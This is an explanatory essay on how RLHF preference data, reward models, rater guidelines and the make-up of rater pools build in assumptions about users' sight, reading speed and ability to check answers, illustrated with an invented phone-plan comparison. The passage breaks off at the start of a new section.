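# Assumptions about users' abilities in preference data and reward models

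## How a reward model is trained, and where the user's abilities enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. People called raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the records of their choices are preference data. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of these choices, then adjust the assistant until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

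Raters usually judge answers on behalf of other people who will use the assistant. Their judgements can rest on an ability assumption, an unwritten premise such as that the user can see the screen, read quickly, or check the answer's claims. The assumed user is the person whose abilities would make the rater's choices correct.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant which of three phone plans is cheapest. Answer A is a colour-coded table followed by 350 words of comment, with advice to check current prices before signing up. Answer B is 120 words of plain sentences that name the cheapest plan first and identify which price is uncertain.

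A rater with good eyesight, a large monitor and a spare browser tab might well choose A because it looks thorough, its colours draw the eye to the cheapest plan, and its advice to check sounds responsible. A blind user with a screen reader (software that turns on-screen text and structure into speech or braille) would hear the table cell by cell, probably without the colours, and then the comment. B is likely the better answer for that user, even though the question and both answers are the same.

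### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers collect preferences. A model, ideally the one in training or a closely related one, writes two or more responses to a prompt. The rater marks a preference on a scale, often with five points running from "A much better" to "B much better", sometimes with eight so that a tie is impossible. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference, so each record is a triple of the prompt x, the chosen response and the rejected one.

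The chosen response in a triple need not be good, or even correct; it only had to be preferred to the rejected one. Zhao (2026) adds in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. For example, if every pair of responses to phone-plan questions compares two tables, the model can't learn from those pairs whether a table is better than plain sentences, however many there are.

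To get from triples to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the average of this loss over all the triples is as small as possible:

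loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the text, which is the prompt followed by the response. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores answer A two points above answer B. If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.13 and little changes. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 2.13, and the next training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

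Only the differences between scores on the same prompt carry information. Zhao gives a short proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 4 for answer A therefore doesn't measure how well A serves anyone, and it means very little unless it is compared with answer B's score on the same prompt.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training also leaves out the reasons for the verdict, meaning the qualities that decided it and their relative weight. If the winning answers in a dataset tend to share a feature such as high detail, the fitted model may score detail more highly everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant. Even if a rater picked A only because its arithmetic was right, training still gives some of the credit to the colours, the table and the 350 words.

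### From a score to an assistant

In the next stage the assistant writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Unrestrained, this process can collapse onto narrow answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The usual objective therefore includes a brake:

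maximise the average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant's probability distribution over answers, π_ref is the same distribution before this stage began, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number β sets the price of moving. In the idealised case the best solution has a simple form, in which each answer's old probability grows or shrinks according to the exponential of its score:

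π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β)

To illustrate with invented figures for the phone plans, suppose 75 per cent of raters choose A. A Bradley-Terry fit then scores A higher than B by log 3, about 1.1 points. If the assistant used to produce A and B equally often, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by nine, so A now appears 90 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the factor is 59,049 and B almost never appears. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once the assistant optimises against it. A mild majority preference for tables among raters may therefore produce an assistant that almost always uses them.

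### Model judges, rubrics and direct preference optimisation

A separately fitted reward model is only one way of using preferences, and the alternatives differ in where an ability assumption could sit.

A model judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or score responses in place of a human rater. Its standards come partly from that prompt and partly from its earlier training. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but doesn't mention who will read the answer or how. It also tells the judge to disregard length. This is meant to counter judges' tendency to reward padding, but taken literally it would stop a judge from marking answer A down for its 350 words when the user has to listen to them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that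 human preference data are noisy with little systematic bias, while data from models are consistent and more biased. If that holds for assumptions about ability, a single judge would apply the same assumptions about the user across an entire dataset, whereas a mixed group of human raters would sometimes disagree.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a response. *CDRRM* (2026) presents rubrics as part of a wider move from opaque single scores to evaluations that people can read. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric for the prompt and a second model uses it to choose between two answers. A rubric can include a criterion about the user's abilities, such as "the user can identify the cheapest plan without seeing colour". But a model that writes rubrics from the prompt is unlikely to include such a criterion when the prompt is just a question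 about phone plans.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It adjusts the assistant on the triples themselves, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Lambert stresses that DPO amounts to learning a reward model inside the assistant. Any assumption in the raters' choices directly affects the assistant's own probabilities, with no separate scoring model to examine first.

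### What r(x,y) leaves out

In all of these formulas, the score depends on the prompt x and the response y, and no variable represents the reader. Given the phone-plan question and answer A, a Bradley-Terry reward model returns the same score whether the person asking is a sighted accountant or a blind student, because the input is the same.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, make the omission explicit by writing the alternative as r(x,y,u), where u is the user. Raw preference data can record who made each choice, but standard practice removes u before training by pooling the choices, for instance by majority vote. The remedies they test include training a reward model for each person and putting a user ID at the start of the prompt, which makes u part of x. Both need data labelled by user, and an ID identifies a person without describing what they can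 see or how fast they read.

So within the preference data, a user's abilities can influence the score in two ways, through what the prompt says and through the habits of those who judged the responses.

Halpern and colleagues define the prompt, x, so that it may include the whole dialogue, so a remark like "I'm using a screen reader" ten messages earlier is still part of it. A product could insert an accessibility setting in the same way. This does not guarantee that the better answer gets a better score, because the reward model has to have learned what the remark implies. If raters who saw such remarks kept choosing tables, the model will have learned to score tables higher for screen-reader users.

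When a prompt doesn't mention the user's abilities, as most questions about phone plans presumably don't, any assumption about them comes from the raters' habits. What a rater assumed, or didn't think to consider, is what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning something that affected the choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the preferences of paid professionals suit the people who later use the model.

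A reward model's scores depend on the pretrained language model it starts from as well as on the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preferences, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Gemma versions gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, and the Llama versions to words about individual achievement. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but did not close. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The experiments tested single words with moral connotations and did not cover layout, length or checking. Pretrained models may also carry assumptions about the ordinary reader, drawn from the habits of people who wrote for readers like themselves, though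 this is only a reasonable guess.

### Seeing, reading and checking

Three assumptions about the user's abilities cover most of what can go wrong with the phone plans. The test for each is to keep the prompt and the two answers fixed, change one of the user's abilities, and see whether the right choice changes.

The seeing assumption is that the user perceives the layout, so rows and columns, colour, bold type and position on the page all count as part of the answer. If a green cell is the only thing in answer A that shows which plan is cheapest, a user who cannot see green has not received the answer, even if the table is accurate.

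The reading assumption is that the user reads quickly and can skim. Someone who skims treats the 350 words as optional and skips to the part that matters. Someone who reads slowly or listens from start to finish spends time on every sentence. The order of the sentences matters a great deal to that person, who therefore benefits more than a skimmer when B names the plan first.

A rater who makes the checking assumption takes for granted that the user can verify the answer's claims. Answer A leaves the user to confirm the prices, which is sound advice for someone who can open three websites and compare the small print, but nearly useless for someone who can't. Answer B points out which price is doubtful, so the user has only one thing to check.

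An assumption about a user's abilities can be correct. A may be the better answer for a sighted, fast-reading user who wants to weigh data allowances against price, and a reward model that always ranked B first would only replace one assumed user with another. The assumption becomes a problem when it is false of the person asking and nothing in the prompt shows that it is.

Prejudice in a model's statements about disabled people is a different fault from a wrong assumption about a user's abilities. If an assistant replied that blind customers should leave phone contracts to a relative, a reviewer could find the prejudice by reading the response alone. Answer A contains nothing demeaning and would pass any filter for hostile or patronising language, but it would still fail the blind user because it doesn't suit that reader. An assistant may have either fault without the other. It may also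 become prejudiced while trying to correct the assumption, for example by giving childish explanations to everyone who mentions a screen reader.

People without disabilities can also lack these abilities, and one person's abilities can change with the situation. A driver with perfect eyesight can't use a table when the answer is read over the car's speakers. On a small phone, the third column may be off the edge of the screen. Dyslexia can make 350 words slow to read, and so can reading in a second language. Checking an answer depends on skill, time and a working connection as much as on any medical condition. The same person may want A at the desk in the morning and B in the car an hour later, but a reward function whose u is a fixed user ID would treat the two requests as identical.

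## What annotation guidelines and rubrics ask raters to reward

Raters usually work from written instructions. A developer could use these to ask raters to consider users who listen to answers or who can't check a price. Several research teams have published their instructions, which range from a few lines to a manual with a five-point scale for every quality.

A guideline or rubric states an assumption about users' abilities if a sentence describes what the user can do. It implies one if a criterion picks out the better answer only for users who have a certain ability. For example, "prefer tables" assumes the user can take in a table at a glance. If the document neither states nor implies an assumption, raters fall back on their own habits. This is weaker evidence of an assumption than an implied one, because a rater may think of a blind user without being prompted.

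### Instructions from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. Raters had to favour outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included using clear language and avoiding "overly long or rambling answers". In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the same task.

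That question puts the rater in the user's place, with the rater's own eyesight, reading speed and web browser. A sighted rater who likes the colour-coded table of phone plans could choose answer A, while a blind rater could follow the same rule just as faithfully and choose B. The assumed user's abilities therefore depend on who is doing the rating.

The excerpt does caution raters against assuming that users share their nationality, noting that "football" should not automatically mean American football and "the president" need not be the American one. It has no similar reminder about sight or reading speed. Raters also answered yes or no to a list of possible faults in each output, such as denigrating a protected class or giving harmful advice, but none concerned layout or length. A rater using that form could easily miss a table that blind customers can't use, though they would catch a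 demeaning remark about those customers.

The project's raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model learned from the training labels, in which raters could favour an answer that seemed useful over one that was accurate. That preference is riskier for users who cannot check the answer.

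Anthropic gave its raters much less direction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers also acted as users, writing their own questions, choosing between two replies and continuing the conversation from the one they picked. A choice made this way may be right for the person who made it, and the assumption about users' abilities enters only when developers apply the resulting reward model to other people.

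Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model trained on their choices made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information to an admission of ignorance. Unlike a crowdworker who never clicks the link, a user who relies on the answer might be worse off for it.

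### HelpSteer3's manual

HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has far more detailed guidelines. Raters scored each of two responses on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness before choosing between them.

The manual explicitly states one assumption about users' abilities: "It is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English." It applies when a response is in the wrong language and raters must deduct points according to the effect on the user. An English answer to a Chinese question loses two points, while a Japanese answer loses four. The assumption affects scores only when users write in a language other than English, and these users are the least likely to be fluent in it.

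Under one criterion, raters should generally prefer answers that are more readable because of "appropriate use of paragraphs, lists, tables, etc. in markdown format". (Markdown is a set of typed symbols that an app turns into headings, bullets and tables.) Major differences in readability and formatting justify the strongest of the three grades of preference. The criterion gives sighted raters no reason to consider whether the formatting still works when a screen reader reads the answer aloud. It won't always mislead them, because properly coded headings and lists can help screen-reader users move around an answer.

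The complexity scale does refer to readers, running from language that children under six can understand to language that requires postgraduate training. The score usually doesn't directly affect which response wins, because raters penalise a response only if it is much simpler or harder than the prompt requires, such as when it is "very hard to understand for an average adult" and a more accessible answer was possible. This protects ordinary adults from jargon but gives no extra protection to people who have more difficulty reading.

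Length, too, has little direct effect. Raters mark down irrelevant or repeated material under coherence and missing information under correctness, and if two responses tie, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. The extra 230 words in answer A therefore do not lower its scores as long as they are relevant. In practice, raters seem to have considered length and detail. Wang and colleagues searched the raters' written reasons for keywords and found that 31.2 per cent included a word such as "concise", "thorough" or "detailed", compared with 9.2 per cent that included a word about complexity. Some of the words about length and detail may refer to completeness rather than reading time.

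The guidelines let raters verify claims with a search engine and free public sources. That should make the labels more accurate, but it doesn't help users check the new claims the assistant will make after training, which no rater has looked up. Two other rules take more account of the user's position. If a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that admits the uncertainty, which would favour B because it points out the doubtful price. Raters may also assume that the conversation will continue, so they can prefer a response that asks a clarifying question. In principle, an assistant could score well by asking whether the user would like a table.

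Raters skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, or that requires information from after July 2024. The comparisons therefore exclude many of the cases where an unchecked mistake would do the most harm. Raters would probably also skip a question about current phone prices.

Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment before giving a score, and prompted it with the guidelines written for human raters. An assumption in those guidelines can thus pass to a model judge.

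### Shorter guidelines and instructions to a model judge

Some instructions describe the user only by preference weights. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowdworkers received a "user preference vector", two numbers that weight helpfulness and verbosity. In the printed example, both numbers are 0.7071, so the weights are equal. Verbosity here means appropriate length, neither too short to help nor "unnecessarily long or repetitive". Whether a 350-word response is unnecessarily long depends partly on how quickly the user can read it, which the two numbers don't include.

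*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its criteria to a model judge that compares answers to questions about images. It tells the judge not to let length influence its decision, but also that "A brief or insufficiently detailed response should not receive a high helpfulness score". Highly structured and detailed responses should score relatively high, and the top mark requires thoroughness and depth. A judge probably could not consistently reward detail while ignoring length.

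One of their worked examples, a question about bypassing computer security, shows how the emphasis on detail can affect a judgment. The explanation rates a list of security tips as more helpful, while acknowledging that it doesn't directly address the question, and criticizes the other response for being brief. By that standard, the plain 120-word answer about phone plans might be marked down for its length. The guidance on helpfulness also tells the judge to consider clarity, instruction-following and completeness but doesn't list factual accuracy, so this part of the prompt does little to protect a user who can't check the answer.

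*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asks annotators to write the criteria themselves. They describe one or more ways in which two responses differ, then mark which response is better in each respect. The guideline gives relevance, coherence and visual quality as examples, but doesn't describe a user.

An advantage of the design is that the reward model takes the written criterion c as input, so its score, r(c,x,y), can rank the same two answers differently when the criterion changes. For example, "the user can follow the answer by ear" could favour B, and "the user can compare all the allowances side by side" could favour A.

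Three doctoral students in computer science annotated the benchmark. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria limit the harm from a lack of diversity among annotators because they leave less room for interpretation. That is reasonable for criteria that exist, but it doesn't help with needs that none of the annotators considered. The team also discarded 23 per cent of the samples because the criteria in them were too vague or too specific, and a criterion about one kind of screen reader might well look too specific.

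Even when a model has a criterion, it doesn't always apply it correctly. With ties allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the tests, matched the human labels 66.54 per cent of the time. It is an old model now, so the figure is a poor guide to current judges, but a developer would still need to test whether a criterion about listening changes the scores.

Rubrics written for a single prompt can describe the reader in more detail. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and one group of conversations tests whether the assistant adapts its language to a health professional or a layperson. A reader's expertise affects how fast they read an answer and how well they can check it, but it is unrelated to whether they can see it.

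The table compares the main documents. "Silent" applies only to the published wording, and raters may have received advice in training sessions or by message.

| Instructions | Who is the user? | How does the user perceive the answer? | Is reading time a cost? | Who checks the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, excerpt for human raters | Implied: someone like the rater | Silent | Implied: overly long answers lose credit | Silent |
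| Bai and colleagues, approach with crowdworkers | Implied: the worker | Left to the worker | Left to the worker | The authors expected little checking |
| Wang and colleagues, guidelines for human raters | Stated: fluent in English; an "average adult" is the yardstick for difficulty | Implied: sees the formatting | Mainly as a tie-breaker | Stated: the rater may search the web; silent on the user |
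| Ji and colleagues, prompt for a model judge | A user, without a description | Implied: benefits from visible structure | No: brief answers lose credit | Silent |
| Jin and colleagues, guideline for annotators | Silent | Left to the annotator | Left to the annotator | Silent |

### Extension, evidence and authority

How serious these gaps are depends on what raters are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

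Raters can act as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can also provide evidence, giving the designers reason to believe, for example, that a medicine's dosage is correct or that a community finds something offensive. Or they can have authority, meaning some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a "mini-legislature".

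Coyne classes the annotators' role in the InstructGPT project as "extension" because its researchers said they were aligning the model with their own preferences. He classes the role in Anthropic's 2022 work as "evidence" because that team left the key terms open and relied on the wisdom of the crowd. Neither team used these labels, and Coyne finds features in both projects that fit another role.

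Suppose the designers of a phone-plan assistant are sighted and like tables. Under extension, a sighted rater who chooses A is correct, while a blind rater who chooses B has made an error the designers can overrule. Any fault lies in what the designers want or how they wrote it down, so adding a sentence to the guidelines might fix much of it. Coyne allows that some designers may prefer to follow an outside standard, such as what works for the person asking. Those designers should choose raters who are good at judging that standard, and their project then starts to resemble one that collects evidence.

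If ratings are treated as evidence, the mismatch makes the rater unreliable. Whether a screen-reader user can find the cheapest plan in answer A is a fact, and a sighted person who looks at the table is badly placed to know it. Hiring more sighted raters could make matters worse. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a group of independent judges becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each judge is right more often than not. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the figures fall to 35 per cent and about 2 per cent. Raters who all judge by eye may be wrong more often than right on this question, and their errors won't be independent either.

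Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular position often know things about it that outsiders miss. He concludes that, for facts about harm, a pool of raters needs a wide range of people more than exact proportions. If the aim is to learn what a population prefers, the developer needs a representative sample and should keep the percentages. If 90 per cent prefer A and 10 per cent prefer B, a majority vote would record only the preference for A.

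Under authority, blind people could object to being excluded from a decision about how assistants present information to them, even if the sighted raters happened to choose B. A random sample of the population would include some blind people, but a majority could still outvote them. Coyne notes that some people think minority groups should have influence even when their numbers are too small to secure it.

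Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and giving each the role that suits it. He assigns matters of style, such as an excited or neutral tone, mainly to extension, since they have no correct answer and companies have an interest in how their products sound. Layout is partly a matter of style, since a company may prefer bullets to paragraphs for its own reasons. But whether a user can get the price from a table has a correct answer, and by Coyne's own test it calls for evidence from people who are in a position to know. HelpSteer3's score for coherence and clarity combines both aspects of layout with contradictions and awkward phrasing.

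Coyne suspects that vague instructions lead raters to adopt different roles without noticing. When told to look for "helpful" outputs, one rater may apply company policy and another a personal standard. Raters could also imagine different users without noticing. One might judge for herself, another might picture an average customer, and a third might picture his father, who has trouble reading a phone screen. The dataset would record only which response each rater preferred. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias as well as poor-quality feedback. Bias is the more likely result here, because raters who can see the screen and read easily will mostly make the same assumptions about the user.

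### Principles for feedback from models

When a model supplies the feedback, written principles do much of what guidelines do for human raters. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against a list of principles. In Coyne's view, the designers extend their judgement by choosing the principles, and the model applies them using the meanings and intuitions it absorbed in pretraining.

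OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's assistants should behave, are the best-known public documents of this kind. A principle about assistive technology, reading level or the user's means of checking a response could affect a very large number of comparisons at once. A general instruction to be clear or helpful would not specify for whom, so the model would rely on its existing assumptions about the reader.

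### Writing for the typical user

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that guidelines need some picture of the user, or raters will each supply their own. When a prompt gives no clue about the user, it makes sense to picture the person most likely to have written it. Most people who ask about phone plans can probably see a table. A rater who imagined every possible disability for every prompt would work slowly and might reward answers that suit nobody very well. The "average adult" in HelpSteer3 does some good because it gives raters a reason to mark down needless jargon.

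The reply applies only to prompts that contain no information about the user. It doesn't cover a prompt that mentions a screen reader, because the typical author of that prompt uses one. The HelpSteer3 guidelines are several pages long and include worked examples about football results and the French language, but none in which the user mentions a disability. Raters would have to decide for themselves what "appropriate use" of a table means in that case. The rule about English fluency has a similar weakness, because it applies assumptions about the general user to people whose prompts suggest they may be different.

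Users who have every ability a guideline assumes may also be less common than they seem. If 90 per cent of users can see the layout, 90 per cent read quickly and 90 per cent can check a claim, and these abilities are independent, only 73 per cent of users have all three. These figures are invented, and the abilities probably tend to occur together, which would raise the total. But a guideline that relies on all three needs evidence of how many users have all three, and none of the documents in the table provides any.

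The reply also doesn't justify ignoring improvements that barely inconvenience the typical user. If answer A named the cheapest plan in its first sentence and then gave the table, a sighted reader would lose perhaps two seconds and a listener could stop after that sentence. A rater who pictures only the typical user has little reason to reward it. One more line in the guidelines would give raters a reason, for instance that when two answers are equally good for most people, they should prefer the one that also works when read aloud.

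## Who the raters are, and how much a minority of them counts

Published guidelines don't settle most questions about users' abilities, so raters answer them by habit, and the make-up of the rater pool matters. A blind person can influence a reward model only by getting into that pool and passing its quality checks. Even then, the developer usually fits one model to everyone's choices, so a small group's choices may barely change it.

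### Recruitment and screening

Developers find raters through data companies, freelance websites and crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks that often pay a few cents each. Denton, Díaz and colleagues observe in *Whose Ground Truth* (2021) that these clients often select workers by quality metrics rather than by knowledge or experience.

Developers can screen raters by how often they agree with the researchers who run the project. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked candidates to rank several model outputs, compared their rankings with its researchers' and looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement. Such a test removes people who click at random, but it could also remove a careful blind candidate who ranks plain answers above tables, if the researchers judged the answers by sight. Anthropic did not filter its 2022 crowdworkers by agreement, and when it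 checked afterwards, they agreed with its researchers only about 63 per cent of the time.

Paying raters per item rewards speed. For *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) hired three postgraduates to compare and score responses. They paid $0.05 per sample and expected each judgement to take 20 seconds on average, which works out at $9 an hour. These raters evaluated finished models, but the arithmetic would be the same for labelling training data. The two phone-plan answers come to about 470 words. A sighted rater would have to read 1,410 words a minute to finish them in 20 seconds, so in practice he would skim. Someone who listened to both at 400 words a minute would need 70 seconds and earn about $2.55 an hour.

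Developers can also screen the labels. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in Anthropic's 2022 dataset four times. In 27 per cent of the training pairs, it consistently preferred the response the crowdworker had rejected. Liu and colleagues count wrong labels as part of the dataset's noise. Many of the labels GPT-4 disagreed with probably were mistakes, but developers can't use this test to tell a mistake from a sound choice by someone whose needs differ from those GPT-4 assumed.

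On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject finished work at no cost, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which can shut the worker out of better-paid tasks. In a survey that Denton and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or not been paid for it.

### Access to crowdwork

Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork*, interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults. They found that people with a variety of disabilities work on these platforms, but that the design of some tasks unintentionally excluded them and could damage their reputations as workers.

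Blind workers often have trouble with the web page before they reach the question. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automatic checker on 100 survey tasks from Mechanical Turk. Only two met Level A of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the lowest of three levels. In 95 of the 100, the checker found controls that a screen reader could not identify, such as a drop-down menu with no label in the code. The team also inspected 12 transcription tasks by hand, one of which involved transcribing audio. A blind person can do that, but all the instructions were in an image with no text description.

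These checks are old, and a flag from an automatic checker doesn't prove that an experienced screen-reader user would fail the task. But blind people have also had trouble in tests. Vashistha and colleagues (2018), in *BSpeak*, had 15 blind first-time users in India try transcription tasks on Mechanical Turk and on BSpeak, the team's own marketplace, where workers transcribe recordings by speaking. The users faced severe barriers on Mechanical Turk, including unlabelled controls. When the team ran BSpeak for two weeks, 24 blind people completed more than 16,000 tasks with 87 per cent accuracy. So the main obstacle was the interface, at least for that kind of work.

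Time limits are another difficulty. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers and found that tasks' completion times and presentation often don't allow for disabled workers' needs. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, had 1,097 respondents on Mechanical Turk, of whom 181 reported a disability. Of those 181, 40 per cent had trouble finishing tasks in the allotted time more often than "sometimes", and 38 per cent needed another person's help that often.

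Of the 31 disabled workers who gave longer answers in a follow-up survey, nine had lost tasks or pay because a task didn't suit their condition. A worker with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and anxiety said requesters had rejected their subjective answers: "my answers were not mainstream and so they rejected me". The worker was guessing at the requesters' motives, but preference comparisons are also subjective, and a requester who checks them against the usual answer could reject unusual ones in the same way.

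Only 25 of the 1,097 respondents (2.3 per cent) had difficulty seeing even with glasses or contact lenses, and some of those presumably don't use a screen reader. Rechkemmer and Yin's survey was posted on the platform itself, so it could not include anyone whose difficulties had already kept them from using the platform.

Developers can recruit raters through organisations instead of an open platform. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) examines a Korean government project in which social enterprises hired and trained people to label objects in video clips. The workers included disabled people, older people and North Korean defectors. They asked questions in group chats, project leaders and trainers answered, and the study found that this community helped people to keep taking part. It also found that workers' labelling decisions varied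 with their backgrounds. Labelling video suits few blind people, but an organisation of screen-reader users could recruit raters for written answers in much the same way.

### Records of who the raters were

Researchers need a dataset's documentation to find out whether its raters include blind people. Denton and colleagues recommend publishing summary statistics on the raters' backgrounds and, where possible, each rater's individual labels alongside the combined label. OpenAI surveyed 19 of InstructGPT's raters and published their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but nothing on disability.

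PRISM, a 2024 preference dataset, is much more thorough. It links the choices of 1,500 people in 75 countries to a survey of each person's age, gender, education, employment, religion, ethnicity and fluency in English. The published fields include none for disability, though participants could mention one when describing themselves in their own words. A researcher could therefore compare older and younger raters, but could not reliably identify blind raters.

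Datasets about a disability can have the same gap. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) lists six annotated collections of stuttered speech. Two don't report who the annotators were, and people who stutter did the labelling in only one.

Tang and colleagues set out to write better annotation guidelines with people who stutter. They began with Sep-28k, a set of about 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Agreement among its original annotators was poor, at 0.25 for blocks, where a speaker gets stuck, and 0.11 for prolonged sounds, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Researchers who stutter later rechecked 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them.

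The team interviewed two AI professionals who stutter and drafted new guidelines based on those interviews. They tested and revised the draft with AI professionals who stutter and with speech-language pathologists, then asked people who stutter to review the annotations of their own speech. Participants identified some kinds of stuttering from changes in breathing, a cue that fluent listeners might miss. The team therefore used the guidelines to draw attention to breathing and pauses, and to warn against the common practice of cutting non-speech sound from training audio.

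The study is only indirect evidence about reward models, because its annotators labelled stuttering in recordings rather than choosing between two answers. It does show that disabled people can change what annotators look for, as well as which label they choose. Screen-reader users who helped write guidelines for rating the phone-plan answers might add a question about whether the answer names the cheapest plan before the table starts. The study also gives a reason not to expect disabled raters to agree with one another, since even people who stutter and experienced clinicians often heard the same clip differently.

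### Keeping only the attentive users

Some preference data come from users. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A blind user who picks one of them is judging for herself, so no rater has to imagine her needs. But users have little reason to choose carefully, and some will click on either answer just to dismiss the question.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to keep only the labels of attentive users. They take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, then infer how attentive each user is from how often that user picks the stronger model:

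P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model's answers. The user's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone who prefers the stronger model's answers at rate μ. Cai and Li use the same known μ for every user in their analysis and tests. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

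Suppose the stronger model tends to answer in tables, the weaker one answers in plain sentences, and μ is 0.8. A user who picks the stronger model 80 per cent of the time gets an η of 1, and one who picks it 65 per cent of the time gets 0.5. A screen-reader user who picks it only 10 per cent of the time would need an η of −1.33. The formula doesn't allow negative values, so the closest fit is 0, the value for choosing at random. If she chose the table twice in 20 comparisons, her record would be more than five million times as likely under random choice as under full attention. The filter would discard her labels, even though her choices are more consistent than those of the user with an η of 1.

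This follows from the formula, not from an experiment with blind users. It could equally affect anyone with a stable minority preference, such as dyslexic users who consistently prefer short answers. Cai and Li note that when one μ doesn't fit everybody, a developer can sort users into clusters or take their prompts into account. Clustering people by how they take in answers would help a screen-reader user, but clustering them by topic would do little because she asks about phone plans like everyone else.

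A developer can show hired raters the same comparison a week later and check whether they make the same choice. A consistent rater who uses a screen reader would pass this test. Cai and Li point out that platforms can't require ordinary users to repeat comparisons. Filters based on gaze or mouse movement would have a more basic problem, since many blind people read without using either.

### One score from a mixed pool

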